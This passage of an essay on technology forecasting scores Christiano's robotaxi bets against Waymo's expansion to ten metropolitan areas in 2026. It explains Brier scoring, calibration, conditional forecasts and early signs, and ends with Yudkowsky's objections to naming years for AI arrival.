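At the start of 2025 the new forecast looked too optimistic. TidBITS's *Waymo Robotaxis Offer a Glimpse of the Future of Driving* (2025) reported that people could hail a Waymo only in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Austin, Atlanta and Miami followed. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) then announced service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando at once, bringing the total to ten metropolitan areas. CultureMap San Antonio's *San Antonio riders can now hail self-driving Waymo robotaxis* gives the date as February 24, 2026.

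In the four new cities, however, Waymo carried only invited people who had downloaded its app. It opened the services to everyone over the following months. Orlando opened to all riders on April 15, according to ClickOrlando's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026), and Miami opened at the same time, according to Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026). Byrom's *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers* (2026) reports that Nashville was open to all by June 29. Waymo fully opened Dallas on August 4, Houston on August 20, and San Antonio and San Diego on October 14.

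The date of the tenth city also depends on how a city is defined. In a 2026 reply to a reader, Christiano counted 11 cities on Waymo's website and wrote that all were among the 50 largest. That is true by metropolitan population, but Orlando is not in the top 50 by population within city limits. The table gives the date under each definition, treating the five oldest services as open to everyone throughout.

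| Who must be able to ride | Ten metropolitan areas | Ten of the 50 largest cities, without Orlando |
|---|---|---|
| Invited passengers | February 24, 2026 | By June 29, 2026 |
| Anyone | August 20, 2026 | By October 14, 2026 |

Counting San Jose and Mesa separately would shorten the wait in the last column. Both are large cities, but they belong to the San Francisco and Phoenix areas. Published counts also differ. Herger (2026), in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, put Waymo's total at the start of September at 15, one more than Compton did.

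The 2016 bet was lost by between two and a half years and a little over three, depending on the reading. The median of January 2026 was one month early on the most generous reading and nearly nine months early on the strictest. The bet for July 2028 would have won easily. "A member of the public can hail" suggests that anyone can, so the later dates seem fairer. Christiano read it this way too, since he thought in 2026 that some cities still had waiting lists and guessed that the test would be met a little before three years were up, though it took slightly longer.

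The version with commutes is harder to settle because nobody publishes, for each city, the share of commute endpoints inside the service area. Christiano multiplies that share by the share of days when the weather lets the cars run. If the cars can run on 95 percent of days, the area has to contain about 53 percent of endpoints. In June, Waymo's Nashville service covered 60 of the city's roughly 500 square miles, so Nashville probably fell short. Christiano's median for this version is January 2027, and it looks doubtful that ten cities will qualify by then.

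Looking back in 2026, he thought that self-driving cars had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016, but only at about the 20th percentile of his own expectations. He apparently meant that in 2016 he would have given an 80 percent chance that they would spread faster than they did. This gives a second point on his distribution of arrival dates, alongside the 60 percent for July 2023, though he supplied it from memory ten years later. If he had written down the whole distribution in 2016, readers could now see that he had allowed for a date like 2026.

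### Scoring the lost bet

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier rule, which takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Christiano's 60 percent gets 0.6², or 0.36. The 30 percent he later preferred would have scored 0.09, and a skeptic's 10 percent would have scored 0.01.

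It is tempting to conclude that the skeptic was the best forecaster. But when an event fails to happen, the lower number always gets the better score, and someone who had called robotaxis impossible would have scored a perfect zero. To see which estimate was reasonable, one would need to know the real chance in 2016. If that chance was p and the forecaster said q, the average score over many such cases is

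p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, and the other is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. Suppose the real chance was 35 percent, the middle of Christiano's later range.

| Estimate | Score, since it did not happen | Score if it had happened | Average if the real chance was 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
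| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

On this assumption, 60 and 10 percent are equally bad, because each is 25 points from 35. Christiano sees the two numbers the same way, but the lost bet can't confirm this, because nobody observed the 35 percent.

The outcome is still some evidence of which forecaster had the better estimate. A forecaster who said 30 percent gave a 70 percent chance to what happened, and one who said 60 percent gave it a 40 percent chance. A reader who trusted the two equally beforehand should now put about 64 percent on the first having had the better estimate, a small change from 50 percent. Losing a dozen bets adds nothing to this evidence, because all of them concerned nearly the same event.

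The Brier rule can also score a whole arrival distribution, by scoring the probability of arrival by each of several dates and averaging the scores. The next table shows the results for the distribution at the beginning of this section and for two people who were certain, one that the tenth city would come in 2021 and the other that it never would. The tenth city came in 2026, so the correct answer is no for the first three dates in the table and yes for the fourth.

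| Forecast made in 2016 | By end of 2019 | By end of 2022 | By end of 2025 | By end of 2030 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 0.12 |
| "In 2021" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| "Never" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% would have been right; said 0% | 0.25 |

The wide distribution scores better, even though its median was also wrong. A forecaster certain of 2026 would have received a perfect score of zero, but nobody in 2016 knew nearly enough to justify that certainty.

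### How many forecasts it takes to judge a forecaster

In a short record, luck can hide whether a forecaster is well calibrated. For n independent forecasts at probability p, the share that come true will usually, about 95 times in 100, fall within a margin m of p, where m is roughly 2√(p(1 − p)/n). The number of forecasts needed for a given margin is therefore

n ≈ 4p(1 − p)/m²

If events happen 60 percent of the time, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 forecasts, and to within 5 points takes nearly 400. With only ten forecasts, it would be unsurprising for anywhere from three to nine of the events to happen. Large errors show up sooner. If events given a 60 percent probability happen only 35 percent of the time, ten forecasts may be enough to raise suspicion.

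Forecasters can produce such probabilities for short-term questions. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the tournament that produced Tetlock's superforecasters. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran it from 2011 to 2015, and volunteers answered hundreds of questions. Accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate, with a correlation of 0.65 between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next.

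Besides calibration, the scores reward how sharply a forecaster separates what will happen from what won't. Someone who says 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.16, while someone who says 93 percent and is right that often is also perfectly calibrated but scores about 0.07, close to the best in the tournament. (Kokotajlo uses Brier's original version, which doubles these figures.)

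Nobody can build up a record like this from ten-year forecasts about technology. A person who made five a year would wait about thirty years for the hundredth result, and many of the forecasts would depend on the same trends. Forecasters could practice on shorter-term questions, but good calibration at six months may not carry over to ten years. Kokotajlo notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. Christiano thinks his predictions about AI have missed in both directions about equally often. He also thinks his overall record is quite good but adds that readers shouldn't believe him, which is the right attitude without a list of the predictions.

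### Bounds, conditions and early signs

Many forecasters don't feel able to fill in a whole distribution. They can still state part of one.

A one-sided bound, such as "not before 2030", suits someone who knows of an obstacle that takes a minimum time to clear but doesn't know how long the rest will take. If a factory takes four years to build and nobody has started, its product won't be on sale in three. The bound helps anyone deciding whether they can safely wait, such as a city that has yet to write rules for driverless taxis, but not an investor, who loses money if the product never comes. A bound also needs a probability. In the distribution above, "90 percent sure that it won't be before 2020" describes the early end. If a forecaster sets many bounds at 90 percent, one in ten should fail, and if none do, the forecaster is setting them too early. Brooks gave his "no earlier than" dates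 without probabilities, so nobody can tell how many of them should have failed.

A conditional forecast, such as "within two years of X", is useful when most of the uncertainty is about when X will happen. Two people may disagree by decades about when a driverless taxi service will first work well in several cities, yet agree on how fast it will spread afterwards. Whether the forecast comes true can depend on the choice of X. "Ten cities within two years of the first public service" would have failed, because Waymo opened in Chandler in October 2020 and served fewer than ten cities two years later. "Ten cities within two years of the third" would have come true by any of the counts above, if the two years began in January 2025, when Waymo had three.

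A conditional forecast gives a date only when combined with a forecast of X. If there is a 60 percent chance of X by the end of 2028, and a 75 percent chance that ten cities follow within two years of it, the chance of ten cities by the end of 2030 is at least 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent. Someone who can watch for X may not need to forecast it. A transport department, for example, could decide now to start hiring inspectors when the third city opens. Forecasters can also use conditions to excuse a wrong forecast. Someone who predicted "by 2021, unless something disrupts the industry" could have blamed the pandemic, a fatal crash or a slow regulator. Forecasters therefore have to name the conditions beforehand and keep them few.

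Forecasters can also list the early signs that would change their minds, and say by how much. Suppose that in July 2023 someone gave a 50 percent chance of ten cities by early 2026. They thought there was an 80 percent chance of seeing three cities by January 2025 if the ten-city forecast was going to come true, and a 40 percent chance if it wasn't. The chance of seeing three cities by then was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60 percent. Seeing them should raise the estimate for ten cities to 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent, and not seeing them should lower it to 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to treat good news as confirmation and bad news as a temporary setback. Of the partial forms, this one is the most useful for people who will have to revise a plan every year.

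The sign has to be one that could show a lack of progress. In a comment on Christiano's post, a reader argued that Starship's delivery robots were growing exponentially, because their total deliveries had doubled from 2 million in October 2021 to 4 million in April 2023. Another reader thought the same figures fitted a company that was not growing, because it had made about as many deliveries in those 18 months as in the 18 months before. A running total can only rise, so deliveries per month would have been a better sign.

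### Objections to naming years

Yudkowsky calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He has avoided turning his intuitions about AI into probabilities because he fears that the numbers would be worse than the intuitions and that he would then rely on them. He also worries that such dates could harm people's mental health.

His main argument takes the form of imaginary conversations with real forecasters. One is Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book projected human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second by then, and they did in 2008. But the date for AI also depended on how fast researchers' understanding would grow and how much computing power they would need at each level of understanding. Nobody had a graph of either, so Moravec's excellent forecast of computing power was useless for predicting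 the date.

Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which compared AI with the human brain and reached a median of 2050. The report gave a very wide range and several alternative calculations. He thinks this made matters worse, because readers trust a number more when so much careful work accompanies it, and they should have rejected the method instead. The objection also applies to arrival distributions, because if the median comes from a bad method, a wide range around it still draws attention to the wrong years.

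His imaginary opponents make the best reply, that he must have a distribution of his own, and he concedes it. Anyone who plans treats some futures as more likely than others, and he admits that he seems to act as if the median were well before 2050. If people act on a distribution anyway, writing it down at least lets others question it. He advises adopting plans that work with no more than two years' warning, which is sensible where such plans exist. But a precaution that takes ten years to prepare cannot wait for that warning, so someone has to judge roughly how likely it is to be needed.

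Yudkowsky also objects much less to ranges than to single years. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", but added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky calls the range more serious and sensible. He also asks people whose models produce a date to make bold predictions about nearer events. That is a good reason to publish early signs along with a distribution.

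Others worry that a figure like 62 percent implies more knowledge than anyone has. Kokotajlo reports evidence against this for short political questions: when researchers rounded the best forecasters' probabilities to the nearest 5 percent (he later said it may have been 10), their accuracy fell, so the fine differences carried information. It would be rash to assume the same of forecasts about technology ten years away, given that Christiano moved his median by half a year in under a minute.

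But forecasters can give a number without making fine distinctions. By the formula above, rounding to the nearest 10 percent moves an estimate by at most 5 points, and if the estimate was exactly right, this worsens the average score by no more than 0.05², or 0.0025. A forecaster who finds 62 percent too exact can say 60 with almost no effect on the score. Words are much less precise, as Sherman Kent's colleagues showed with "serious possibility". Rounding does serious harm only near the ends of the scale, where it can turn a 3 percent chance of disaster into zero.
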